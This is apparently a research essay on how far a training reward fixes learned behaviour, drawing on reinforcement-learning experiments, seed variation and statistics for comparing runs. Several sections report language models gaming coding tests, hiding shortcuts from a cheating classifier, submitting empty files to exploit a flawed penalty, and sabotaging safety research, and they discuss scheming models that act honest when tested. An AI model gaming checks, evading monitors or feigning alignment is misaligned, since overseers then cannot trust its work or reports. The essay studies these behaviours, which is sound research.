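These runs trained Qwen3-8B on harder problems, where the model could revise its program after seeing a test fail. The reward was V − 10ψ, with another version of the truthfulness probe. In many runs, the model eventually stopped submitting programs. The table shows the percentage of 60 test problems on which the model submitted an empty file in each run.

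| Step | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 8 | Seed 9 | Seed 10 | Seed 11 | Seed 12 | Seed 13 | Seed 14 | Seed 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 55 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 63 | 17 | 75 |
| 240 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 83 | 97 | 82 | 47 | 93 | 45 | 13 |
| 360 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 20 | 100 |

At step 120, five of the ten runs submitted a program at least 83% of the time, and the other five usually submitted nothing. By step 360, nine almost always submitted nothing, and only seed 14 still tried most problems. Someone who stopped at step 120 might have concluded that this reward produces two kinds of model.

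The likely cause is a flaw in the penalty. Over steps 61 to 120, the probe's mistakes lowered the reward of honest programs that passed the test by an average of 1.99, while passing earned only 1. Submitting an empty file may well have been the better choice under this reward, and most runs eventually learned to do it. The seed mainly affected how soon they did, though it could also reverse the trend for a while, as in seed 15, which went from 75% empty files to 13% and then to 100%. With more training, the runs with one visible test might also have become more alike, or less.

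In another group of runs, more training led to more cheating. The penalty in these runs came from a text classifier that looked only at which words and word pairs a program contained. At first it recognized most shortcuts. Between steps 121 and 240, 46% of the programs that passed the test during training were cheating, and the classifier gave 339 of these 344 cheating programs a score below 0.5. The model had largely stopped writing the comments whose words the classifier relied on, such as those naming a shortcut.

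A few of the eight runs produced most of these undetected shortcuts. On new problems, the average share of passing programs that cheated was 19.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 47.6%. Programs that cheated and evaded the classifier received more reward than programs that failed without cheating, but only some runs had learned to exploit this gap in the penalty yet. If every run trained for longer, the variation could disappear because more of them would cheat.

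### Whether accuracy is more stable than behavior

Accuracy barely varied in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on programming-contest problems. One reward required a program to pass every test with an input length below 1,000, and another required it to pass all tests. A slow program can pass the small tests but run out of time on the large ones, so the looser reward leaves room for a mild form of reward hacking.

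They repeated the training with three seeds for each of three such rewards. The table gives averages and standard deviations, in percent, for the 32-billion-weight model trained with the loosest and strictest of these rewards. The failure rates are for hard problems only.

| Reward | Problems solved | Failed by exceeding time or memory limits | Failed by a wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|---|
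| Small tests only | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 0.7 |
| All tests | 61.6 ± 0.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 49.0 ± 3.3 |

Accuracy barely depended on either the seed or the reward, but the reward changed how the programs failed. Under the looser reward, the model's programs exceeded the limits about twice as often, and the difference was several times the standard deviation between seeds. The same pattern held for the smaller model, whose accuracy varied somewhat more, by about 0.7 to 1 point. Because a program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, the researchers rechecked these failures for one run per reward and relabeled between 5% and 32% of them as incorrect programs. After the relabeling, the looser reward still had more programs that exceeded the limits.

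The failure rates varied more between seeds than accuracy did, by up to 3.3 points compared with 0.5. Part of this difference must come from measuring failures on fewer problems. Still, the reward here predicted a model's tendency to write slow programs well. That tendency is a disposition, so dispositions can be stable between seeds, as accuracy was.

The type of behavior may explain why these runs agreed so much better than those with one visible test. Printing the expected answer is a trick that works on every problem, so once the model has earned reward with it on a few problems, it can learn to use the trick on all the others. Whether a program is too slow depends on the problem, and a lucky sample on one problem has little effect on the next, so the average over many problems varies less from run to run. But the experiments also differed in model size, amount of training (120 steps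 in one and thousands in the other) and much else, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in which problems they can solve. When Zheng and colleagues mixed the weights of their loosely and strictly trained models in different proportions, the solve rate stayed nearly flat, but 47% of the hard problems were solved by some mixtures and not others. Some of this variation is probably sampling noise, since they drew only ten answers per problem.

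*Why2Speak* provides a case where neither accuracy nor behavior separated the rewards. Its task was to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given point in a group conversation or stay silent. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct decision. The faithfulness reward was

r = C × (1 + 0.3 × D)

where C is 1 if the decision is correct, and D is 1 if cutting the model's written reasoning short would have changed it. A correct decision that depended on the full reasoning thus earned 1.3.

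On a standard accuracy measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, the untrained model scored 0.536, the accuracy-trained model 0.520 and the faithfulness-trained model 0.549. *Why2Speak* treats these scores as indistinguishable because repeated runs with the same reward varied by as much. The faithfulness reward was meant to make a model's decisions depend more strongly on its reasoning. The strength of this dependence also varied from run to run, and the reward did not measurably increase it.

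With the accuracy reward C alone, two models that make the same decisions earn the same amount, whether or not their reasoning influences those decisions. C therefore doesn't determine how strongly decisions depend on reasoning. The faithfulness bonus was meant to make them depend on it, but it may have rewarded the wrong thing. Replacing the removed reasoning with meaningless filler changed more decisions than cutting it short, so a model could earn the bonus just by needing some text in that place.

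Weak learning may have contributed to the variation. When all eight sampled answers make the same wrong decision, GRPO has no contrast to learn from, and *Why2Speak* gives this as one reason training improved the model so little. If the reward provides little guidance, random drift can account for much of the change in the model.

### Fine-tuning without a reward, and different pretraining seeds

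Behavior can also differ between seeds when models learn from examples instead of rewards. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models to imitate insecure code and, separately, secure code, using two seeds per model. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model rated the completions' alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned on a seed if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code.

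Two of the 12 models were misaligned on both seeds, three on only one, and seven on neither. The seed seems to have changed the size of the effect more than its direction, since in all three mixed cases the insecure version also scored worse on the other seed. Those mixed results partly reflect the significance cutoff. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.99 points worse on one seed and 2.06 on the other, and only the larger drop was significant. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned on both seeds with drops of 1.02 and 1.21.

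The seed also affected when models became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint before Qwen3-235B became misaligned was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned at step 8 with both seeds, although it had already learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill. Success at the training task was therefore little help in predicting how the model would answer other questions a few steps later. These results come from imitation training with only two seeds per model, so they can show only that this gap between skill and wider behavior also occurs outside reinforcement learning.

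All these models had the same pretrained starting point. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) instead compared models pretrained with different seeds, measuring how much their next-word predictions differed. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged, and later slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smallest. Large amounts of shared data can evidently make up for different initial weights. But pretraining directly optimizes next-word prediction on ordinary text, so agreement there does not mean the models would respond alike to a chance to cheat.

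### Rewarding the same hack under different instructions

The strongest evidence that a language model's reward does not fully determine its wider behavior comes from changing the instructions instead of the seed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used in real training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

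They then repeated the training with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases and still earned reward for it, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Plausibly, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, but with permission it learns only to do what the prompt allows.

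In the notation π = F(R, E, A, C, s), the rule for scoring a program stayed the same, but E changed because the prompt is part of what the model observes. The two models also learned from different data, because changing the prompt changes the reasoning and programs a model writes. But a description of the reward alone ("one point for passing the tests") fits both models equally well and omits what made one much more dangerous than the other.

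The same caution applies to what Jiang and colleagues call cheating in their experiments with Qwen3-8B. Their prompt told the model that a program would count as success if it recognized the example inputs and printed the expected outputs. A model that learns this shortcut has followed its instructions, so its behavior may not predict what it would do without that permission.

Inoculation has limits. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a related experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), who modified the training data of GPT-4.1-mini in this way and reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%. Targeted prompts could still bring back much of the unwanted behavior, so the training had apparently hidden some of it instead of preventing the model from learning it.

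Reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misalignment. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating and found that some became misaligned more broadly. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. The models again learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. They trained on examples of the same cheating, and how far it spread to other behavior depended on the starting model.

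## What the cases have in common and what they imply about values

The table compares the seven cases. Its last column shows whether anyone made the results more alike without changing the reward function.

| Case | Held fixed | Varied | Equal returns? | Where the difference appeared | Did it shrink under the same reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah scores | Reward, algorithm, environment, code | Seed | No | In training | Not tried on these runs; a repair to the algorithm nearly removed it on a walking task |
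| Same algorithm, different code | Reward, named algorithm | Code, sometimes with other settings | Often not | In training | Partly; a shared episode limit removed it on three Atari games |
| Gaits and sepsis treatments | Reward, algorithm, environment or patient records | Seed | Similar on average for robots, only estimated for patients | In training conditions | Yes for robots; not tried for patients |
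| Hanabi conventions | Reward, algorithm, game, network design | Seed | Nearly, with copies of themselves | Conventions formed in training but cost points only with new partners | Yes, with shuffled colors or more randomness |
| Color and shape in mazes | Reward, algorithm, kind of maze | Seed, which also set the training mazes | Apparently, since the agents all learned the task | Off-distribution | Not tried |
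| Maze training histories | Algorithm, network design, kind of maze | Goals, their order and distractors | Agents mostly succeeded | Off-distribution | Not tried |
| Language models with one visible test | Reward, algorithm, starting model | Seed | No without the cheating penalty, unknown with it | In training | Not tried; longer training did it in related runs |

The Hanabi agents and the maze agents that chose between color and shape provide the clearest evidence, because runs within each batch differed only in their seed and the agents learned their task well. The other cases are weaker because some runs failed, researchers could not measure the returns precisely, or something besides the seed changed.

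### From seeds to dispositions

In the notation π = F(R, E, A, C, s), the argument has five steps.

1. Several runs share the reward function R, the environment E, the algorithm A and the code C.
2. They differ only in the seed s.
3. The trained agents have different dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations.
4. If the reward function alone fixed an agent's dispositions, runs with the same R would produce the same dispositions.
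5. So the reward function does not by itself fix dispositions.

The argument is valid, and one pair of agents is enough to show that reward underdetermines learned behavior. In the same test mazes, Agent-3016 went to the green line and Agent-3472 went to the yellow gem. The two agents had the same reward, E, A and C, so even together these did not determine which target an agent would go to.

Step 3 has to concern agents that earn close to the best possible return, so the HalfCheetah scores contribute little to the argument.

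It is also possible to measure how much is left open. If a share p of runs develops one disposition and the rest develop another, the uncertainty about a new run is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. It is 1 bit for an even split, 0.47 bits if nine runs in ten agree, and 0 if all of them do. The maze agents that trained on a red line later split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. For that choice, someone who knew everything about the training except the seed would have been almost as uncertain as someone guessing at random.

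### Two stronger conclusions

Predicting dispositions may still be possible when the reward underdetermines them, but it requires other information, which is often available. Brown and Young predicted most of their agents' preferences from the objects the agents had trained on. Even when individual runs are unpredictable, the share of runs that develop each disposition may be stable.

Underdetermination by reward does not imply that the values an agent ends up with are arbitrary. The maze agent that trained with cheese near the top-right corner is evidence against the assumption, made in some theoretical arguments about trained agents, that training picks a goal at random from all the goals compatible with the training rewards. Its rewards were compatible with countless goals that have nothing to do with cheese or the top-right corner when the cheese is somewhere else, such as "go to the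 cheese if it is near the top-right corner, and otherwise go to the bottom-left corner." In new mazes, the agent nevertheless went to the cheese or toward the top-right corner, both of which had accompanied reward in training.

One reason is that gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Training is unlikely to find a policy that earns a high return if slightly different versions of it earn almost nothing. A policy whose rough versions already earn something is much easier to reach. The network's design and inputs further narrow which policies training is likely to find, as the color channels did.

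### Unfinished training

A critic might say that the runs differ only because training stopped too early. That objection accounts for much of the spread in robot scores. It also fits the ten language-model runs that Jiang and colleagues followed for 360 steps, since nine of them ended up submitting almost nothing but empty files.

More training does not always remove a difference between seeds, though. Jiang and colleagues trained the same ten seeds with another cheating penalty, based on a probe that reads the model's internal states as it writes a program. Late in the first 120 steps, this penalty deducted an average of 0.05 points from honest programs that passed the test, compared with 1.99 for the truthfulness probe. At step 120, seed 3 still submitted an empty file on 87% of test problems and seed 11 on all of them. By step 360, seed 11 had fallen to 27%, but seed 3 had risen to 98%.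 None of the other eight runs was above 35%. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and identical empty answers provide none, which may be why seed 3 never recovered.

The objection fails completely where training gives both outcomes the same reward. No amount of further training would break the exact tie between two Hanabi color conventions. An agent trained only on mazes with a yellow line would never earn a reward that depended on how it responds to a green one, however long it trained.

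In practice, everyone who uses a trained agent has to stop training it at some point, so a difference that would disappear after ten times as much training still affects what the agent does now.

### What the algorithm adds

The reward and the algorithm together might determine the outcome even if the reward alone does not. Hussing and colleagues got their simulated cheetahs to start alike by changing the rule the algorithm uses to set its temperature. On a difficult hopping task, every run reached the same performance once the new temperature rule was strict enough. Adding randomness to training also made separately trained Hanabi agents compatible.

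These results support the objection for particular algorithms. But runs of the ordinary versions of those algorithms diverged even with the same reward and algorithm.

The combined effect of a reward and an algorithm can also be hard to predict. Jiang and colleagues gave some training problems a visible test that demanded a wrong answer, so no honest program could pass it. They compared their two probes at a low penalty weight of 0.5. A program that cheated and passed kept a reward of about 0.66 with the truthfulness probe and 0.56 with the probe that reads the model's states as it writes. On new problems, cheating was more common under the second probe, which imposed the larger penalty: 81% of the programs that passed were cheating, compared with 53% under the truthfulness probe. Each figure is an average over 16 seeds, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

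Variation between runs also makes it harder to learn what a reward function does. Designers usually change the reward function, retrain the agent and check how it behaves. Hussing and colleagues warn that an apparent improvement may be due to chance. If half of all runs end in one behavior and half in another, two runs with the same reward function will behave differently half the time (2 × ½ × ½). A designer who had changed the reward between the two runs could easily credit the change with an effect it did not have.

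### From behavior to values

Every experiment in the table measured behavior. A value, meaning an internal state that makes an agent seek an outcome, is one of several possible causes of a behavioral disposition. The Hanabi agents used different means to the same end, and many of the maze agents may have differed mainly in which colors they could detect. These experiments therefore do not show that two runs with the same reward had different values.

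Reward still arguably constrains values less than it constrains actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the agent does, and several motives can produce the same action. An assistant might give an honest answer because it aims to be honest, because it wants approval, or because it expects a lie to be caught. The same answer would earn the same reward in all three cases. When the reward leaves several actions open, it also leaves open the different motives behind them, and usually several motives for each action.

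*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the most dangerous version of this. A schemer is a model that performs well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer and an honest model could give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation, and had been through standard training on long real-world tasks.

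The argument shows only that different motives are compatible with the reward. Nearly every run might still end up with the same motive if networks arrive at it far more easily than at the others. The argument predicts that runs will agree more closely in what they do during training than in why they do it. It also predicts that a change in training can alter a model's motives without changing the rewarded actions. Inoculation prompting fits this prediction, because the model kept reward hacking but became much less misaligned elsewhere. However, the experiment does not isolate motives, since the training data changed too.

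Some rewards do depend on a network's internals. The penalties that Jiang and colleagues used come from probes, which read the network's internal states, so two models that write the same program can receive different rewards if they process it differently. Such rewards could in principle constrain motives directly, but training can also change the states that a probe reads. Jiang and colleagues measured how much training changed the difference in internal states between cheating and honest programs, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change in direction. The score was 0.95 for states read across the program's code and 0.61 for states read at the model's answer about its truthfulness. This suggests that training changes some internal signals less than others, though the comparison is rough because the first score averages over hundreds of positions in the text and the second uses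 only one.

### Runs that share a pretrained model

Language models might vary less than the other agents because every run starts from a copy of the same pretrained model. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which for a language model is usually the starting model. If the penalty is α times the KL divergence, the best policy for a single decision satisfies

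π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/α)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Hussing and colleagues give the general form, in which the action's long-term value takes the place of r.

Suppose a model can solve a coding problem in two ways that earn the same reward, and the starting model uses method 1 in 90% of its answers. The exponential factor is the same for both methods, so the best policy also uses method 1 in 90% of its answers. Runs that reached this policy would all use method 1 at the same rate, even though the reward doesn't favor either method.

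If method 2 receives 0.01 more reward, the share of answers that use it rises from 10% to only 11% when α = 0.1, but to more than 99.9% when α = 0.001. The algorithm's α setting thus determines whether a small difference in reward outweighs the starting model's tendencies.

If pretrained models turn out to vary less, this may only mean that pretraining settles much of what the reward leaves open. Developers could then predict behavior better, but they would need to study the starting model to do so.

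Real runs also fall short of the ideal policy. The ten runs that drifted toward empty files had a penalty of this kind, with a weight of 0.1, and still differed greatly at step 120. Sampling luck is one possible cause. Suppose only two of eight sampled answers are correct, and both happen to begin with a summary. GRPO makes everything in those answers more likely, including the summary. Later groups then contain more summaries, so more of the correct answers have one. A habit that contributes nothing to correctness can become established this way in one run and not in another.

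### Trivial differences

Training corrects tendencies that lower the reward, so the remaining variation between seeds should be greatest in behavior that doesn't affect the reward. This partly supports the view that seeds affect only things nobody cares about, such as which color stands for "play this card".

A reward can leave out things that matter a great deal to people. A reward for passing tests is the same whether or not the model would also sabotage safety research. A small internal difference can also have large consequences. The color channel a maze agent used made almost no difference in training, but it later determined which object many of the agents went to. In the sepsis study, the seed affected how often policies recommended a powerful drug.

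There is less evidence that important traits vary. No case in the table shows two runs that earned the same reward but differed in something like honesty. The language model that kept cheating despite a heavy penalty comes closest, but its reward is unknown. The objection therefore fairly describes the cleanest evidence, which comes from simple games and mazes where little is at stake. But it is a poor reason to expect important traits to be stable, because nobody has tested them under the same conditions.

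### When runs agree

Disagreement between runs is evidence that the reward left something open, but runs can also agree when the reward did not fix the outcome. They share an architecture, a data format and often a starting model, and any of these can lead every run to the same unintended goal.

In the original maze experiment, agents trained with the seeds that Langosco and colleagues tried consistently preferred the yellow gem, although the reward had never distinguished color from shape.

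By contrast, seven language-model runs without a cheating penalty all learned to hack, probably because hacking earned the most reward.

Changing only the seed cannot show whether runs agree because of the reward or because of something else they share. A better test would keep the reward fixed and change something else, such as the network design, the image format or the starting model. If the runs still agree, the reward becomes a more likely explanation. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it, so the coin's original placement had caused much of that behavior.

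### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. If path dependence is high, the parts of a network that form early vary from run to run, last until the end of training and shape the parts that form later. If it is low, better parts replace the early ones, and runs end up alike whatever order they learned things in. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth, and they ask whether traits like deceptiveness, and the goals of more capable models, vary between runs.

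One proposal is to measure path dependence by testing how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one and how well one run predicts another. If path dependence is high, the half-trained model should predict the finished model well and other runs should predict it poorly, with the reverse if path dependence is low. The proposal leaves open whether the two kinds of predictability trade off this way.

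The earlier cases include one near each extreme of path dependence. Most of the walking robots that had made no progress halfway through training never made any, although other seeds did well, which is expected under high path dependence. The language models that drifted toward empty files behaved very differently from one another at step 120, but nearly all behaved alike by step 360. A check partway through would have been misleading, as expected under low path dependence. Both examples come from reinforcement learning, so path dependence seems to vary with the training setup.

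One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected more path dependence in reinforcement learning than in ordinary next-word training. The commenter argued that the main source relevant to safety would be a model's influence on its own training data, which next-word training normally lacks but which could arise if language models were trained on their own written reasoning. The larger spread of scores in reinforcement learning is consistent with this view, although scores are only indirect evidence about goals.

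Another commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Someone replied by describing a small network trained on toy data. Using a penalty on large weights for only the first 100 or so steps produced a different result from never using it, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

The commenter also pointed out that a simple intervention could change the final model even if almost every random starting point led to the same one. If only one run in 10¹⁵ would reach the other model by chance, an intervention has to supply log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 50 bits of selection to produce it reliably, which the commenter thought simple interventions could easily do. The skeptic accepted that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, since the path would make no difference in normal training.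 Under either description, agreement between seeds does not show that other changes to training would leave the final model unchanged.

Another comment suggested that path dependence is low for a model's overall error but moderate to high for specific behaviors. Several of the cases fit this pattern, including Hanabi agents that scored almost the same when each played with copies of itself but used incompatible conventions, and coding models that differed more in how they failed than in how many problems they solved.

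High path dependence would also make dispositions harder to reproduce. Hebbar and Hubinger note that two laboratories might then have to match their training procedures very closely to get the same behavior. The comparisons of PPO and TRPO code show that small details can change scores, but nobody measured whether those details also changed what successful agents pursued.

### Reward as reinforcement

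In algorithms like PPO, reward determines which of the agent's recent actions become more likely. Some researchers therefore argue that, despite its name, a reward function should not be read as a description of a goal, and that training will not usually produce agents whose main aim is reward itself.

Their reasoning applies to the maze. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a yellow line, training selects for earning reward, but it selects equally for reaching lines, reaching yellow things and anything else that always accompanies the reward. Selection for reward therefore gives no special reason to expect an agent that seeks reward. This view predicts that different seeds will produce agents that pursue different correlates of reward. The maze agents fit that prediction, though they could get reward only by reaching an object.

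A direct test would make an agent choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. None of the seven cases included such a test. A language model that prints the expected answer has found an unintended way to pass, but this does not show that it cares about the reward it receives.

The argument is weaker for language models. An agent that begins with random weights has no concept of reward when training starts, so reward-seeking plans can hardly be among the first things that training strengthens. A language model's pretraining data includes text about reward and reinforcement learning. If the pretrained model already has some tendency to reason about how to get a high reward, reinforcement learning could strengthen that tendency from the start.

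A related approach treats training as selection among patterns of computation inside the network. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. Wanting reward, wanting to do the task and scheming can all produce highly rewarded behavior, so selection on behavior alone will not eliminate any of them. The dominant motive then depends largely on how easily the network arrives at each one. On this account, runs with different seeds should show very similar rewarded behavior, and their motives should differ only if several are about equally easy to reach.

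### Similar functions whatever the path

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) presents evidence that the path matters relatively little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to adjust a network's weights using small batches of data. The paper calls a network's input-output mapping a function, and compares two ways of finding a function f that fits a training set S without error.

One is to train networks with SGD from random initial weights and record how often they learn each function. The other involves no training at all. Imagine drawing random weights over and over, keeping only the draws that happen to fit S, and counting how often each function appears among them. For any function that fits the data, this second probability is

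P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f and P(S) is the chance that they fit the training set.

The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. In both, a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the probability. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of a network's preference for simple functions that generalize well. If random weights already favor such functions, training mostly finds functions that were common before it began.

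This does not imply that runs will agree. Suppose random weights produce a detector for the green channel with a probability of 3 in a billion, one for the red channel also with 3 in a billion, and one for the line's shape with 1 in a billion. If nothing else fits the training data, the probabilities after training are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Two separate runs would find the same detector with probability

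(3/7)² + (3/7)² + (1/7)² = 19/49 ≈ 39%

A process that ignores the training path can therefore still produce maze agents that behave differently. Runs would produce the same behavior only if one function were far more common than all the others that fit the data.

This view does predict that the order of training makes little difference. Brown and Young found that agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders sometimes ended up with different preferences, which counts against that prediction. But the paper behind this view studied networks that learned from fixed datasets. It made no claim about agents that generate their own data or switch from one goal to another, and it acknowledges smaller effects that depend on the optimizer.

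### Whether the path matters for scheming

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith first considers the possibility that the path doesn't matter. SGD might strongly favor models that are simple or that need little computation to choose an action. If it can always reach the kind of model it favors, enough training will produce that kind regardless of the path. A schemer might have a simpler goal than other models, but it also has to use computation on its strategy, so it is unclear whether SGD would favor schemers.

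For the rest of the discussion, he assumes that the order in which SGD builds a model has a lasting effect. He notes that people often assume this when they argue about scheming, since they suppose a schemer appears fairly early and then protects its goals from further training.

He describes two ways this could happen. A model might develop an ambitious long-term goal that happens to go along with good performance, and later realize that performing well in training helps it keep that goal. Or a model might come to understand its situation while its goal still earns less than the maximum reward, and SGD would then change the goal into a nearby one that earns more.

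Many long-term goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may well be the nearest to the model's current goals. Carlsmith compares this to a house with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles. If their locations are random and independent, the nearest one is Chinese with probability 100/110, or about 91%. He also gives reasons to doubt the comparison. The Chinese restaurants might all be in one distant neighborhood, and earlier training should already have moved the model close to the goal the designers rewarded. SGD also moves in small steps, so it can turn a model into a schemer only if partial changes toward scheming already raise the reward.

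If the path training takes matters in this way, runs with the same reward could produce models with different goals, depending on what each model was pursuing when it came to understand its situation. If the path does not matter, nearly all runs should produce models with the same kind of goal, whether or not it is the intended one.

Comparing the finished models would be harder than comparing maze agents. A maze agent walks to the object it prefers, but a scheming model has a reason to act like an honest one whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Models from ten runs could therefore behave alike in every test even if some were scheming.

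## What past runs can say about the next one

If ten training runs all produce well-behaved models, the eleventh may still turn out differently, even if the tests are reliable and no model behaves deceptively during them. A recipe is everything in π = F(R, E, A, C, s) except the seed s. Each run is one draw from a recipe's possible results, so predicting the next run from past ones is a sampling problem.

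### One model or its recipe

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained model (an "artifact") from claims about the procedure that created it. Most researchers had studied BERT, an early language model, through a few published copies. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new ones that differed from each other only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The original BERT beat all 25 on one standard test and did worse than them on another. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but a researcher who had only the original could not have known which of its results were typical.

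Testing one model more thoroughly does not help with claims about the recipe. If a researcher trains n models and gives each its own m tests, the estimate of the recipe's average has a variance of

σ²_run/n + σ²_test/(n × m)

where σ_run is the spread between models and σ_test the spread between tests of the same model. Suppose half of all runs produce a model that always cheats and half produce one that never does. Ten thousand tests of a single model will put its cheating rate at 0% or 100% with almost no error, and both figures are 50 points away from the recipe's average. More tests shrink only the second term.

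### Rare dispositions

Agent-439 was the only one of 512 maze agents with its particular preference. Suppose the true probability of that preference is 1 in 512. Ten runs would then all miss it with probability

(511/512)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of runs has to be

n = ln 0.05 / ln(511/512) ≈ 1,530

Even 512 runs would include such an agent only 63% of the time.

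The same reasoning limits what you can conclude when an outcome has never appeared. If each run has probability p of producing the outcome, the probability that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n.

| Runs without the outcome | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
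| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A best guess differs from the bound and depends on how likely each rate seemed beforehand. If every rate from 0 to 1 had seemed equally likely, the chance of the outcome in the next run, after n runs without it, would be 1/(n + 2), or about 8% for n = 10. Someone with good reason to think the outcome rare would put the chance lower.

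A single case is also weak evidence of how common a behavior is. If one agent in 512 shows it, the 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, even before accounting for the search that turned up Agent-439.

### How many runs a comparison needs

In the coding experiment by Jiang and colleagues, seven of ten runs hacked without a cheating penalty and two of ten with it. The exact 95% interval for the hacking rate is 35% to 93% without the penalty and 3% to 56% with it. Fisher's test asks how often chance alone would produce such a difference. Nine of the 20 runs hacked, and if the penalty had no effect, any nine would be equally likely to be the hackers. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20. In 5,860 of them, at least seven are in the group without the penalty, and in another 5,860 at least seven are in the group with it. This gives

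p = 11,720 / 167,960 ≈ 0.07

With the same proportions in 20 runs each (14 against 4), p would be about 0.004.

For scores, the usual formula for the number of runs per recipe is

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference you want to detect. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to the reinforcement learning of language models. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes 16 runs per recipe to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

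Applying the formula requires an estimate of σ, which Colas and colleagues recommend getting from a pilot study. They compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's weights. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each would miss a real difference of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

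But small pilots tend to underestimate σ. In one of the paper's calculations, an estimate 40% too low cut the prescribed number of runs from 17 to 7. The paper therefore advises at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs afterwards than the formula prescribes.

Dispositions can vary much more than scores. Jiang and colleagues also compared their two cheating probes at a penalty weight of 1, using 16 seeds each. On average, 30% of passing programs cheated under the probe that reads the model's states as it writes, and 39% under the truthfulness probe. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 36 points lower to 18 points higher for the first probe, which implies that the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of about 55 points. Detecting a true difference of nine points would take roughly 300 pairs.

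### Why averages can mislead

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, made the case for reporting intervals instead of single averages. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score was still quite uncertain with 50 runs, while most papers on this benchmark had used three or five. A common interval today, used for example in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), is

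average ± 1.96 × σ/√n

This interval describes the average, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. A prediction for one new run also has to include the spread between runs, which doesn't shrink:

average ± 1.96 × σ × √(1 + 1/n)

Ten DDPG runs on HalfCheetah had an average return of 3,690 and a standard deviation of 1,086. Based on these runs, the recipe's average return is estimated to be between about 3,020 and 4,360, and the next run's return between about 1,460 and 5,920. The range for the next run assumes that returns follow a bell curve, although a larger sample seemed to have two clusters.

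Averaging scores across runs is useful because someone choosing an algorithm usually wants to know how well it does in general, and a score halfway between two others has a clear meaning. But an average describes dispositions poorly when runs fall into distinct kinds. For example, if half the models always cheat and half never do, the average cheating rate is 50%, even though no model cheats half the time.

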